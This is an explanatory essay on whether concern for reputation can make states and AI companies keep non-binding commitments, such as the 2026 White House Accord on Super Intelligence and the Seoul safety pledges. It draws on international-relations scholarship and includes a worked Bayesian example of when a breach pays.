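# Reputation for Compliance and AI Agreements

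## What is a reputation for compliance, and which AI promises could it attach to?

An actor's reputation for compliance is what others believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it keeps its commitments. Scholars of international relations have long used the idea to explain why states keep promises that nobody can force them to keep. Most promises that governments and companies have made about advanced AI are also ones that nobody can force them to keep. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check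 that monitoring, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the arrangement.

The one-page agreement is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the long extracts in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* contain no penalty for a company that ignores it. The signatories have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord itself provides for no fine or lawsuit if a company misses those dates, so any pressure to keep the agreement has to come from elsewhere, and reputation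 is the usual candidate.

### The basic terms

Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement or pledge requires, whatever the motive. A company that hires its auditor by 31 December because an insurer insisted has complied as fully as one that did so to keep its word. A good compliance record is therefore weak evidence that reputation matters, since the parties may have feared for their reputations or may have found their promises easy to keep.

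An actor's reputation is a belief that others hold about it. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) treats a state's reputation as a summary of what other states currently believe about how it will act on its commitments. The more reliable they expect it to be, the better its reputation. Standing is the access and treatment an actor receives from others, such as market access, shared research, contracts or security cooperation. An actor's standing does not always match its reputation. For example, a ministry may conclude that a supplier's promises are very unreliable but keep buying from it because nobody else sells anything as good.

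A regime is the set of rules, bodies and shared expectations that govern one field of international relations. Trade has a dense regime, centred on the World Trade Organization. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has parts of one: a series of summits, some pledges, and a network of government AI safety institutes. The US Commerce Secretary named the network's founding members in May 2024, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

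Soft law means written international commitments that are not legally binding. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a company or state that no law required it to make. A promise can be voluntary and still be legally binding. For example, nobody has to sign a commercial contract, but it binds those who do.

### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Downs and Jones imagine someone who hires a teenager to build a website and finds that the teenager can't do it. The customer could respond in several ways, only one of which involves reputation.

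If the customer refuses to pay, that is reciprocity, in which the other party stops keeping its side of the same agreement. If the customer gets the boy's parents to stop his allowance, that is retaliation, a penalty on the one who broke the agreement. In Downs and Jones's version, the customer hardly knows the boy and drops a plan to pay him to look after the house, car and pets through January and February. The customer may bear him no ill will and has only stopped expecting him to keep his word.

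The same responses occur between states. Suppose a group of oil producers agrees to limit output, and one of them pumps more than its share to pay for fighting a rebellion. The other members go back to pumping freely, which is reciprocity. They might also block the offender's other exports, which would be retaliation. A government outside the oil agreement learns of the breach and asks for stricter terms before it signs a pipeline contract with the same country, which is the reputational response. It concerns future conduct under a different agreement, and it comes from a government that the breach did not hurt.

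Downs and Jones group the victim's immediate response with any penalty from the organisation that runs the agreement, and contrast both with reputation. For AI, it also helps to separate reciprocity from retaliation, because many company pledges leave little room for reciprocity. For example, all four layers of control in the Accord are duties of the companies. If xAI hired no auditor, its customers would have no matching obligation to drop. Rival signatories could dismiss their own auditors, but that seems unlikely to trouble xAI.

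When a breach in one field brings a response in another, the response is often issue linkage, which means making treatment in one field depend on conduct in another. These cases are difficult because issue linkage can look like an effect of reputation. Downs and Jones give the example of sanctions on Iraq for violating the weapons-inspection terms of its agreement with the United Nations. In their reading, governments impose such sanctions to force a change of behaviour, not because they have inferred that a country that blocks inspectors will also break its trade agreements or default on its loans.

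Their test for telling lost trust from coercion is where a state cuts cooperation. A state that has lost trust cuts it where another breach would hurt that state most, while a state trying to coerce cuts it where the loss would hurt the violator most. By that standard, the periodic American threats to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights were coercive, because Washington did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other governments made no threats.

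The test also applies to companies. A government that cancels an AI developer's contract after a safety breach may be worried about its own systems, or it may want to punish the developer. Sometimes the contract that exposes the government most is also the one whose loss would hurt the developer most, and then the test can't distinguish between these motives.

The distinction also affects policy. Downs and Jones complain that researchers regularly credit reputation for any cooperation they find, which encourages them to recommend publicising who complies and who doesn't. If the parties complied because they feared the victim's response, more publicity won't help, since the victim usually already knows about a violation. Likewise, a public scorecard of AI companies' promises is useful only if someone outside the agreement reads it and then deals differently with low-scoring companies.

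### Honour and reliability

Downs and Jones distinguish two senses in which international lawyers use the word "reputation". One is the extent to which others consider a state an honourable member of the international community, and the other is how reliably it upholds its commitments. For example, a widely disliked government may still pay its debts on time.

Either kind of reputation could make a state more likely to comply, and a record of reliability presumably helps a state to be thought honourable. But according to Downs and Jones, as of 2002 nobody had a theory of how the two are linked. They study reliability because it determines how valuable a state is as a prospective partner and how much others will commit in return. They concede that a violation might damage a state's social esteem as much as its credibility, or more.

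From here on, a developer's reputation means how reliably others expect it to keep its promises. Breaking a promise damages that reputation if, for example, a hospital choosing a model to handle patient records, or a government deciding whether to share its test results with the developer, then expects less of the developer's next promise. When Trump called the Accord "morally binding", he was appealing to honour instead. Shame may well move some executives more than a loss of trust does, but it is a different mechanism and would need different evidence.

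### Why the idea carries so much weight

Neoliberal institutionalism is the school of international relations which holds that self-interested states can cooperate through institutions without a world government. But circumstances change, and sooner or later a state finds that it would gain by breaking an agreement. No police force will stop it, so the theory needs a self-interested reason for the state to comply anyway.

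Reputation is a large part of the answer, and Downs and Jones call it the linchpin of the theory. They quote Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) is one of the school's central books. Keohane argued that egoistic governments may follow a regime's rules "even when myopic self-interest counsels them not to" because they care about their reputation, fear retaliation and worry about setting precedents. As theorists grew more doubtful about formal multilateral enforcement, they relied more on reputation.

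On the traditional view, a state has one general reputation, so a breach anywhere lowers its value as a partner in every current and future agreement. Downs and Jones think the real effect is weaker and narrower, and they report that the literature contains no detailed justification for the traditional view.

If the traditional view is right, a government or company that breaks an AI safety pledge puts all its other dealings at risk, so a pledge without penalties may hold up quite well. If the effect on reputation is narrow, there may be almost nothing to enforce the same pledge. A lack of legal force doesn't by itself make a pledge weak, because reputation also works outside treaty law, in tacit bargains and ordinary diplomatic talk.

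### The main AI promises

Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held in the United Kingdom. Critics called the summit "worthy but toothless", according to Fortune (2024).

A few months earlier, the Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described these commitments as non-binding. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

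At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised, among other things, to publish how they would measure their models' risks. ETCentric lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

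The newest promise between states dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

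| Promise | Who promised | To whom | Does it bind in law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, including the US, China and the UK | One another | No |
| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | The Biden administration and the public | No |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, others later | The governments behind the summit and the public | No |
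| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | The US and Chinese governments | Each other | No; the two sides announced a consensus between leaders, not a treaty |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Six companies; Trump also signed | The White House, customers and the public | No |

Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed all three company pledges, so an observer has more evidence for judging them than for judging a newcomer. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024, but Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September 2026 and did not sign the Accord. Because a company can't break a promise it never made, staying out may be the safest choice for a firm that cares only about its record of reliability.

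The administration that received the 2023 promises left office in January 2025, so if anyone still holds the companies to them, it must be some other audience.

### Who might hold the reputation

A reputation belongs to a particular audience. Downs and Jones observed in 2002 that staff in the office of the UN Secretary-General knew the United States as a country behind on its dues, while European officials knew it as one that paid its NATO bills. Each group was aware of the other's experience and planned around its own. In the same way, a company may have one reputation with its engineers and another with the banks that lend to it. For AI promises the plausible audiences are these:

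- **Other governments.** This is the audience in the classic theory. A government that doubts another's word can share less, insist on inspection or decline the next agreement. Governments also buy from AI companies and regulate them, so they judge companies as well as each other.
- **Customers.** The signatories of the Accord gave the confidence of customers and the public as a purpose of its controls. A customer can take its business elsewhere, provided that a comparable product exists.
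- **Investors.** They have reason to care about a broken promise if it points to later costs, such as lawsuits or new regulation. They can also push the other way, and mark a company down for keeping a promise that delays a product.
- **Employees.** They often learn of a breach first, and they can resign, refuse to join or speak publicly.
- **Courts.** A judge isn't choosing a partner for a future deal, so courts fit the theory badly. They may still matter. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A broken pledge might then turn up as evidence in a negligence case, which would be legal liability and not a loss of trust.
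- **Voters.** They have no contract to cancel, but they can press for laws. The White House held its September meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, Rugaber and colleagues reported, at a time of bipartisan local opposition to data centres. Voters may not distinguish much between companies either, so one firm's breach could bring regulation on all of them.

These audiences can react only to breaches they hear about. Downs and Jones note that information about compliance with many agreements is extremely poor and often rests on self-reporting. Under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so directors and some employees may know of a failure long before a customer or a foreign government does.

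## How can concern for reputation make a state or company keep a promise?

Governments often follow rules that they would benefit from breaking. The United States, for instance, spent years obeying monetary rules that limited its freedom of action before it abandoned the Bretton Woods system in August 1971. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane tries to explain why a purely selfish government would do this. A government that looked at each issue in isolation would always take the action that benefited it most on that issue, which Keohane calls following its myopic self-interest.

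### Keohane's argument

Governments usually deal with each other repeatedly. Keohane imagines a member of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want import quotas. The government would like to grant them, but quotas would break the GATT's rules, and it also hopes to open foreign markets for its semiconductors. Once it considers those other negotiations, it may refuse the quotas.

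Keohane finds that retaliation is an unreliable deterrent to breaking an agreement. It also hurts the government that carries it out, and if a violation harms each country only a little, each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. When he wrote, GATT members had used the agreement's retaliation provisions only once, and ineffectively. A selfish government also has little reason to worry about setting a bad precedent, because the harm from the precedent falls on everyone while the violator keeps the whole gain.

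In Keohane's view, reputation partly solves this problem because the violator itself suffers from a bad reputation. When a government breaks an agreement and other governments notice, they think it less likely to keep its word. When it proposes another agreement, some of them refuse, and others insist on better terms to make up for the risk. If the government can foresee this and expects to lose more from it than it would gain from the breach, it keeps the agreement.

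Keohane compares a government's potential partners to people buying a used car. The seller knows whether the car is good and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers less or walks away, even when the car is sound. Similarly, a government knows better than its partners whether it intends to keep a promise. A record of keeping promises reassures them, so they accept deals they would otherwise turn down.

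He also finds a parallel in the work of Elizabeth Colson, an anthropologist who studied societies without a central authority. In these small groups, whose members dealt with each other all the time, a bad reputation was one of the main punishments. People cared less about what someone had done than about what they were likely to do next. Frontier AI resembles these groups in one respect, since a handful of developers and governments repeatedly meet at the same summits and sign pledges together.

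### What observers learn from a breach

Andrew Guzman, a lawyer and economist, made reputation central to a general theory of international law in *How International Law Works* (2008). He explains compliance by reciprocity, retaliation and reputation, which he calls the "three Rs". *Symposium on Andrew Guzman's How International Law Works* called his discussion of reputation the most novel and controversial part of the book. In *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), the law professor Rachel Brewster writes that Guzman treats reputation as a major reason states obey international law, and possibly the main one.

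*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) presents a model in which some breaches matter much more than others, because a state's reputation changes only when others learn something from its conduct. The paper begins with the simplest theory, in which a state gains reputation whenever it complies and loses it whenever it doesn't, but that theory would let Iceland and Lesotho improve their reputations by promising not to invade each other. Nobody expects either to invade, so nobody learns anything when they don't. A breach can be equally uninformative. If a country neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of its territory unsafe for inspectors, other states would have expected that and have no reason to trust it less.

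Guzman defines a state's reputation by how much others think it would give up to keep its word. Suppose other governments believe a state would forgo up to $5 billion to honour a treaty. If it broke the treaty to gain $1 billion, they would lower their estimate, but if it did so to gain $50 billion, they would not, because they expected it to. Others expect a state with a worse reputation to give in to smaller temptations, so it can improve its reputation by resisting one of them.

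This also limits what an AI company can gain from an easy promise. If a developer already had a team checking its safety monitoring when it signed the White House Accord, keeping one will earn it little extra trust.

### The condition for keeping a promise

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let V be the yearly value to an actor of the cooperation it would get if everyone trusted it fully, and let b0 be the probability its partners assign to its being reliable. Assume that partners cooperate in proportion to their trust, so that if they think there is a 60% chance the actor is reliable, it receives 0.6 × V a year. After they see a breach, their belief falls to b1, and the actor loses V × (b0 − b1) every year.

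The losses begin next year and continue, but most actors care less about a loss the further off it is. The discount factor δ measures this. When δ is 0.9, a loss next year counts for 90% as much as the same loss today, and a loss in two years counts for 81%. The weights for all future years add up to δ/(1−δ), which is 9 here, so a permanent loss of $1 million a year counts as much as losing $9 million now.

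Partners might never find out about the breach, so the actor multiplies the loss by p, the chance of detection. It then compares the result with g, the gain from the breach. Here g means everything the actor gains by breaking its promise, after subtracting whatever it would suffer through reciprocity and retaliation. The actor keeps its promise if:

g ≤ p × [δ/(1−δ)] × V × (b0 − b1)

This version is harsher than real life in one way, since it assumes that lost trust never comes back.

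### A worked example

To apply the condition, we need to know how far a breach lowers belief. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose that 100 companies look alike from outside, but 60 are reliable and 40 are not. Each makes a promise clear enough that anyone who sees a breach will recognise it. Reliable companies break their promise 5% of the time, perhaps through accidents, and unreliable ones 50% of the time. That produces 3 breaches by reliable companies and 20 by unreliable ones. An observer who sees one of these 23 breaches should therefore lower the probability that the company is reliable from 0.60 to 3/23, or about 0.13.

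Now let V be 5, in billions of dollars if one likes. The fall in belief costs the company about 2.35 a year, and with δ at 0.9 the total loss is about 21. If the company would gain 10 by breaking its promise, its decision depends on detection:

- At p = 0.8 the expected loss is 16.9, so it keeps the promise.
- At p = 0.4 the expected loss is 8.5, so it breaks the promise.

The tipping point is a detection chance of about 47%. Nothing about the company's character or the promise has changed between the two cases.

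The example ignores the trust that a company gains when others see it comply. Of the 77 companies that keep their promises, 57 are reliable, so an observer who sees a company comply should raise the estimated probability that it is reliable from 0.60 to 0.74. If partners were as likely to learn of compliance as of a breach, the company would have about 11 at stake even at p = 0.4, and would keep its promise. An auditor who publicly confirms good conduct might therefore encourage compliance as much as one who exposes bad conduct.

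The loss from a breach also depends on how much partners trusted the company to begin with. If they gave it only a 20% chance of being reliable, it would have so little trust to lose that a breach would lose it only about 8, and it would take the gain of 10 even if it was certain to be found out. But a company that partners think 95% likely to be reliable would lose only about 13, less than the company in the original example, because many observers would assume its breach was an accident.

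### Who has to notice, and what they have to conclude

Concern for reputation can make a state or company keep a promise only if its partners would see a breach. Keohane cites Philip Heymann's point that this concern gives no incentive to obey a rule when one's actions are secret. AI promises vary a lot in how easily others can check them. Anyone can check whether a signatory of the Accord has named an outside auditor, but very few people could check whether China or the United States keeps humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed.

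Governments seem to treat an open breach as worse than a discreet evasion. In the period before Keohane wrote, the United States often limited imports by getting exporting countries to accept "voluntary" restraints. Ordinary quotas would have been simpler to arrange and would have kept more of the profits at home, but they would have openly violated the GATT. This is some evidence that governments are reluctant to break a clear rule when others are watching. But they can still evade the rule, and American manufacturers got much of their protection anyway.

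Observers must also know who is responsible. If thieves steal a developer's model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the developer neglected the security it had promised or the thieves beat good security. Downs and Jones accept that poor oversight can lead one state to accuse another wrongly, but doubt this happens often, because both sides have an interest in clearing up such mistakes. An AI developer might find it harder to clear up a wrongful accusation, because it would have to show outsiders confidential details of its defences.

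The harm a breach does to a state's reputation also depends on whether other governments think its cause will last. Brewster discusses the widespread claim that the Bush administration damaged America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions at Guantanamo Bay. If other governments blamed the administration's views, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, it would take longer. If they blamed a constitution that gives the president great freedom in wartime, hardly anything a later president did would change their minds. In that last case, the country's reputation might be a good guide to its conduct, but it would give the president little reason to comply, because compliance wouldn't improve it.

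The same reasoning applies when a company changes its chief executive or owner. It also applies across subjects. Downs and Jones argue that a breach usually damages trust only in similar agreements.

Finally, the observers must have something the state or company wants. Guzman points out that a state with many negotiations ahead has more reason to protect its reputation than one with few. Similarly, an AI developer that needs hospitals and banks to trust its safety claims has more to lose than one whose customers can test everything they care about for themselves.

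### Short horizons and very large prizes

A state may last for centuries, but the people who decide whether it keeps a promise will usually leave office within a few years. Brewster thinks this is a serious problem for Guzman's model, which treats the state as one long-lived person. A government with two years left in office may count only the losses that occur in those two years.

In the worked example, that reduces the loss from about 21 to 4, so the government would break its promise for a gain of 10 even if everyone were sure to find out. At p = 0.8, it would keep the promise only if it expected nine more years in power, longer than two full terms of an American president. Leaders may look somewhat further ahead if they care what happens to their party after they go, but Brewster notes that parties worry about the next election too. A dictator who feels secure may plan for decades, but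 autocrats aren't necessarily more patient than elected leaders, since one who faces an uprising may not plan beyond the month.

Companies have the same problem. A start-up that will run out of money next year unless it releases a model has little reason to care whether others will trust it in five years. A profitable company whose founder expects to run it for decades has much more reason to protect its reputation.

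Even a patient actor will break its promise if the prize is large enough. With V at 5 and δ at 0.9, a company that had everyone's complete trust and lost it forever by cheating could lose at most 45, so it would cheat for any gain above that. A decisive lead in AI, one so large that rivals could never catch up, might well be worth more than all the cooperation a company or state could lose by cheating.

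Such a prize would also weaken the other parts of the condition. The winner might no longer need partners, or its partners might have nobody else to turn to, so V would shrink. Observers would also expect the breach. Guzman says that when the incentive to break a promise is strong enough, every state will break it and other states will expect this, so no state loses reputation. In the example, suppose the prize tempts reliable companies to break their promise 80% of the time and unreliable ones 95%. A breach then lowers observers' belief that the company is reliable only from 0.60 to 0.56, and the loss falls from 21 to about 2.

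Reputation alone therefore seems particularly unreliable in a race for a decisive lead, though most AI promises involve much smaller temptations. A developer that skips one safety test may gain a few weeks, which may add very little to its chance of winning such a lead. But if its leaders are convinced that the next few weeks will decide the race, they will act as if g were enormous, whether or not they are right.

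In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner are sceptical that treaties can solve problems that require many states to cooperate. They argue that a reputation for compliance won't always be a state's main concern. Guzman agrees, but replies that every influence on a state works at the margin, and that reputation can still tip a close decision.

### Can reputation work where reciprocity and retaliation fail?

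Guzman's boldest claim is about agreements to protect something that everyone shares, such as the climate. Reciprocity works badly in these agreements. If one country pollutes more than it promised, the others only harm themselves by polluting more in return. Retaliation works badly too, for the reasons Keohane gave. According to Brewster's account of the 2008 book, Guzman thinks reputation avoids both problems. A government loses nothing by thinking less of a violator, and many governments can do so at once.

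If he is right, reputation should be especially useful for AI safety. Suppose one developer stops testing its models for dangerous capabilities. If its rivals responded by stopping their own tests, everyone would be less safe, including the rivals. They could instead lower their opinion of the developer without any risk.

Brewster replies that a low opinion harms a violator only if others act on it, and acting on it can be self-defeating. Her example is the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited developed countries' emissions. She did not expect countries that met their targets to shut violators out of future environmental agreements, because excluding them would harm the climate more than the original violation. The best response might even be to offer violators aid or easier targets. Similarly, it would be odd to punish the most advanced AI developer for breaking one safety pledge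 by excluding it from the next.

Brewster seems to have the stronger argument on this point, at least when only membership of similar agreements is at stake. Guzman's mechanism needs someone who can withdraw a benefit without damaging the shared good. A hospital could buy its AI model from another company, or a government could demand stricter terms in an unrelated contract, without harming AI safety. That does not mean they would do so because of a broken safety pledge.

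*Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, raises a broader objection. It praises Guzman's book but says that none of the three Rs really applies to some treaties with many members, such as the Rome Statute, which established the court. If so, a state might comply with such a treaty for reasons that Guzman's theory leaves out.

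### Does the theory assume the size of the loss?

Brewster's most damaging criticism is that Guzman's theory can explain any outcome. In 2002 the Bush administration raised tariffs on steel in violation of World Trade Organization law. This could be read as showing a disregard for international agreements in general, which would make it harder for the United States to conclude trade, security and human rights agreements for years. It could also be read as affecting only America's reputation in trade, or even just in politically sensitive industries like steel. Because Guzman's theory allows both readings, an analyst can decide that the harm to a state's reputation from a violation would be large whenever the state complies, and small whenever it doesn't.

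The inequality has the same weakness if one fills in the numbers afterwards. Halving V in the worked example makes the company break its promise at p = 0.8 instead of keeping it, and nobody has measured V for an AI developer well enough to rule out either value. The example therefore shows only that reputation could be enough to protect a promise.

Brewster accepts that reputation promotes compliance to some degree, but objects to building a theory on it without a way to assess how large its effect is. Guzman had described the understanding of reputation as "primitive" in 2006 and called for more empirical research.

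The condition implies some predictions that don't depend on the exact numbers. Other things being equal, actors should keep more promises when breaches become easier to detect, and fewer when their leaders expect to leave soon or when the gain from cheating rises. Fear of retaliation could produce the same changes, so researchers would have to rule it out before attributing them to reputation.

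## Does breaking one agreement harm a state's standing in others?

A state risks more by breaking an agreement the further the damage to its reputation spreads, and this makes V larger in the last section's inequality. A state that was trusted less only in later AI talks would lose little, because there are few AI agreements and most of them require little.

Other scholars disagree with the traditional view that a state has a single reputation. They think a state has separate ("segmented") reputations in different fields or agreements, and that observers learn little about one from a breach in another.

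### Why a state might have several reputations

Downs and Jones start from the fact that a state's compliance often varies widely between agreements. Other governments can see this, and it would be irrational to ignore it. A bank considering a loan to a country wants to know whether that country repays its loans. The country's average record across loans, fishing quotas and human rights treaties is of little use to the bank.

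They consider two ways to defend the idea of a single reputation. The first is that a state has something like a character, perhaps because of its leaders' ideology or its geopolitical position, so a breach anywhere is evidence of how it will act everywhere. But then its compliance record should be fairly uniform, as we expect an honest person to be honest in most dealings, and states' records aren't uniform. The second is that states deliberately cultivate a good name. That could explain uneven records, since a state may care more about its name in some fields than in others. But once other states notice the difference, they will treat the fields separately, and the state will have several reputations "whether it likes it or not".

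To explain the uneven records, Downs and Jones borrow from the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who blamed most treaty violations on ambiguous wording, states' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and unexpected social, economic or political change, rather than on calculated cheating. All of these causes vary from one agreement to the next. The United States, for instance, has a far harder time than Switzerland enforcing the convention on trade in endangered species, because it has much more territory and border traffic. A mild recession might make a state late with its loan payments but affect its compliance with a pesticide agreement quite differently.

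This may also explain why states don't agree on harsher penalties. Many GATT members did not want aggressive enforcement because they knew they would sometimes want to protect their own industries when unemployment was high. A government that expects to need the same leniency has little reason to treat another government's temporary tariff as proof of bad faith.

### The two conditions

In Downs and Jones's model, each agreement brings a state some benefit, and keeping it has a cost that fluctuates. The state complies as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. So the less a state values an agreement, the more often it breaks it. If the same cost affects two agreements, a small rise may make the state break only the less valuable one, but any rise large enough to make it break the more valuable one will make it break both.

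It follows, they argue, that a breach should reduce trust in another agreement only if two conditions hold:

1. The same or similar sources of fluctuating cost affect both agreements.
2. The state values the other agreement the same as the broken one, or less.

Suppose a state has a defence agreement worth 10 to it with a large ally and another worth 4 with a small ally (the numbers are invented). Trouble with its military budget raises the cost of honouring each agreement by the same amount. If the state abandons the large ally, the cost must be above 10, so the small ally should expect to be abandoned too. If it abandons the small ally, the cost is above 4 but may still be well below 10, so Downs and Jones would say the large ally need not worry. The state also has a fishing agreement worth 3, which costs more or less to keep depending on fish stocks. Its fishing partners learn nothing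 in either case, because the military budget doesn't affect fish stocks.

The second condition is probably too strict. If observers thought the cost was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, the large ally would start with a 17% chance of being abandoned. Once the state abandoned the small ally, observers could rule out any cost below 4, and that chance would rise to 25%. The large ally would therefore learn something, but much less than the small ally would learn if the state abandoned the large one, which would raise the small ally's chance of being abandoned from 67% to 100%.

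Downs and Jones use the model to criticise the habit of assuming that every setback damages a country's credibility. When a few members of Haiti's security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, a US policymaker reportedly complained that US credibility had suffered. Downs and Jones predict that he did not advise his superiors to call Germany and promise that the United States would still defend it, because the Germans would never have thought that Washington valued the two commitments equally. Similarly, the United States and the European Union quarrelled over bananas while acting together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia, and the quarrel did little to hinder the war.

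The model implies that reputation protects strong states better than weak ones. States tend to value their relationships with large states most, so when a government breaks an agreement with a large state, nearly all its other partners worry that it will break theirs too, while few worry when it breaks one with a small state. This applies to agreements such as alliances and trade deals, in which members can withhold benefits from a single partner. Breaking an environmental agreement harms all the members at once, so the effect on a state's reputation depends on how much it valued the agreement as a whole.

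Downs and Jones expect reputation to encourage compliance most in trade and security, because recessions and military crises also affect agreements in other fields. They expect it to encourage compliance least in environmental protection and human rights. This ranking is mostly a guess because, as they acknowledge, little is known about how closely the burdens of different agreements rise and fall together.

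They make an exception for new states and new regimes, whose standing in other agreements can suffer when they break one. The teenager who couldn't build a website lost the house-sitting job because the customer hardly knew him. A customer who had known him since childhood would have concluded only that he was bad at programming. Until a new state has a record in several fields, partners have little else to judge it by, and they are likely to test it on minor agreements first.

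### What a change of government does

A state may have separate reputations for different periods as well as for different subjects. Brewster's Guantanamo example suggests that a new government can fairly easily repair damage that others blame on its predecessor's views.

Brewster also argues that a breach in one field can make compliance in another more likely. If voters elect a Green Party, the new government may be more likely to keep the country's environmental treaties and less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation. A breach of the trade agreement would then show that the country's policy goals had changed, not necessarily that it disrespected agreements in general.

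Even within one field, a bad record does not always lead to exclusion. Brewster notes that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new human rights treaties. These invitations are weaker evidence than they seem, since the other members may want those governments in the treaty precisely because they don't trust them.

Andrew Blandford, a lawyer, thinks Brewster overstates the importance of changes of government. In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011), he observes that essentially the same people had long been making the decisions in several of the states the West found most threatening, including China and Russia. He adds that outsiders understand other countries' politics poorly and rely on a state's record as a shorthand. He therefore expects a new government to inherit the old reputation until it provides strong evidence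 of better behaviour.

Each argument seems right about some countries. A government's record is a reasonable guide to how the next government will behave, unless power alternates between parties that disagree about the agreement. In that case, an election result helps other states predict whether the country will comply.

### Guzman's reply

Guzman accepts that a state may well have several reputations, but denies that this makes reputation unimportant. A state with a good record in trade and a poor one on the environment will find it easier to conclude trade agreements, and so has a strong reason to protect its reputation in trade. It has much less reason to keep its environmental promises, since it has little reputation to lose there and may not think a better one is worth the effort of building. Separate reputations can therefore still sustain compliance in fields where states already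 behave well, but they help less in others.

Guzman went further in his 2008 book. According to Brewster, he compared the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, which shrink as they move away from the point of impact. He reasoned that a state that breaks a promise has probably shown that it cares less about the future than others had thought, and that a state's patience affects its conduct under every agreement. Brewster's Green Party example is a reply to this, since that government could be perfectly patient and still break the trade agreement.

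If a state has a single reputation, a breach should reduce trust by a similar amount in all its agreements. If Guzman is right, the loss should be smaller in agreements less like the one the state broke, but not zero. If Downs and Jones are right, the loss should be limited to agreements the state might break for the same reasons.

### Evidence from within one field

The best-known evidence on reputation and lending comes from Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of loans to governments. According to Blandford, Tomz found that investors interpret a country's repayment history fairly rationally and take its circumstances into account. Tomz concluded that the historical tests supported the reputational theory.

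This is consistent with an earlier model by Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck, which Downs and Jones cite. In the model, a government's ability to repay depends partly on luck. Some defaults are therefore excusable, and a government keeps its reputation if it does what lenders expected in the circumstances.

Downs and Jones also mention the American states that had trouble with their debts in the 1840s. Foreign creditors could not sue in federal court, yet states agreed to repay them, which the economist William English attributes largely to concern for reputation. The case is useful because it rules out one of the main alternative explanations, the threat of a lawsuit.

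But sovereign debt is an unusually easy case for the theory. A loan contract sets out amounts and dates, so lenders can tell when a government misses a payment. Blandford adds that institutional investors have financial data and can spread their risk over many borrowers. More importantly, these studies show what happens when a defaulter borrows again, not whether its allies trust it less.

Another group of studies concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) compares which governments accepted this obligation and which of them kept it, and argues that concern for reputation explains the pattern. Governments that placed a high value on the rule of law at home complied more, which fits this explanation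 if investors already trusted them to protect property and they did not want to risk that trust. Governments were also more likely to violate the obligation when many others were doing so, particularly in their own region. This fits too, since investors learn little from a breach that all of a country's neighbours have committed, but an economic crisis across the region could equally explain it.

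Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, raised a more basic problem. If governments accept Article VIII only when they already expect to keep it, they will have good records even if the commitment never changes their behavior. Researchers usually control for factors that influence both the decision to sign and later conduct, but some of these, such as a government's private determination to keep its markets open, are hard to measure. Von Stein developed a statistical method to separate the commitment's effect from both measured and hidden factors, applied it to Article VIII, and concluded that selection accounted for much of the treaty's apparent effect.

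This weakens the evidence that fear for their reputations makes members comply after they join. Reputation could still affect who joins, since a government that worries about being seen to break its word has a good reason to stay out. And if the governments that sign are mostly reliable, investors can treat signing as some evidence of a government's reliability.

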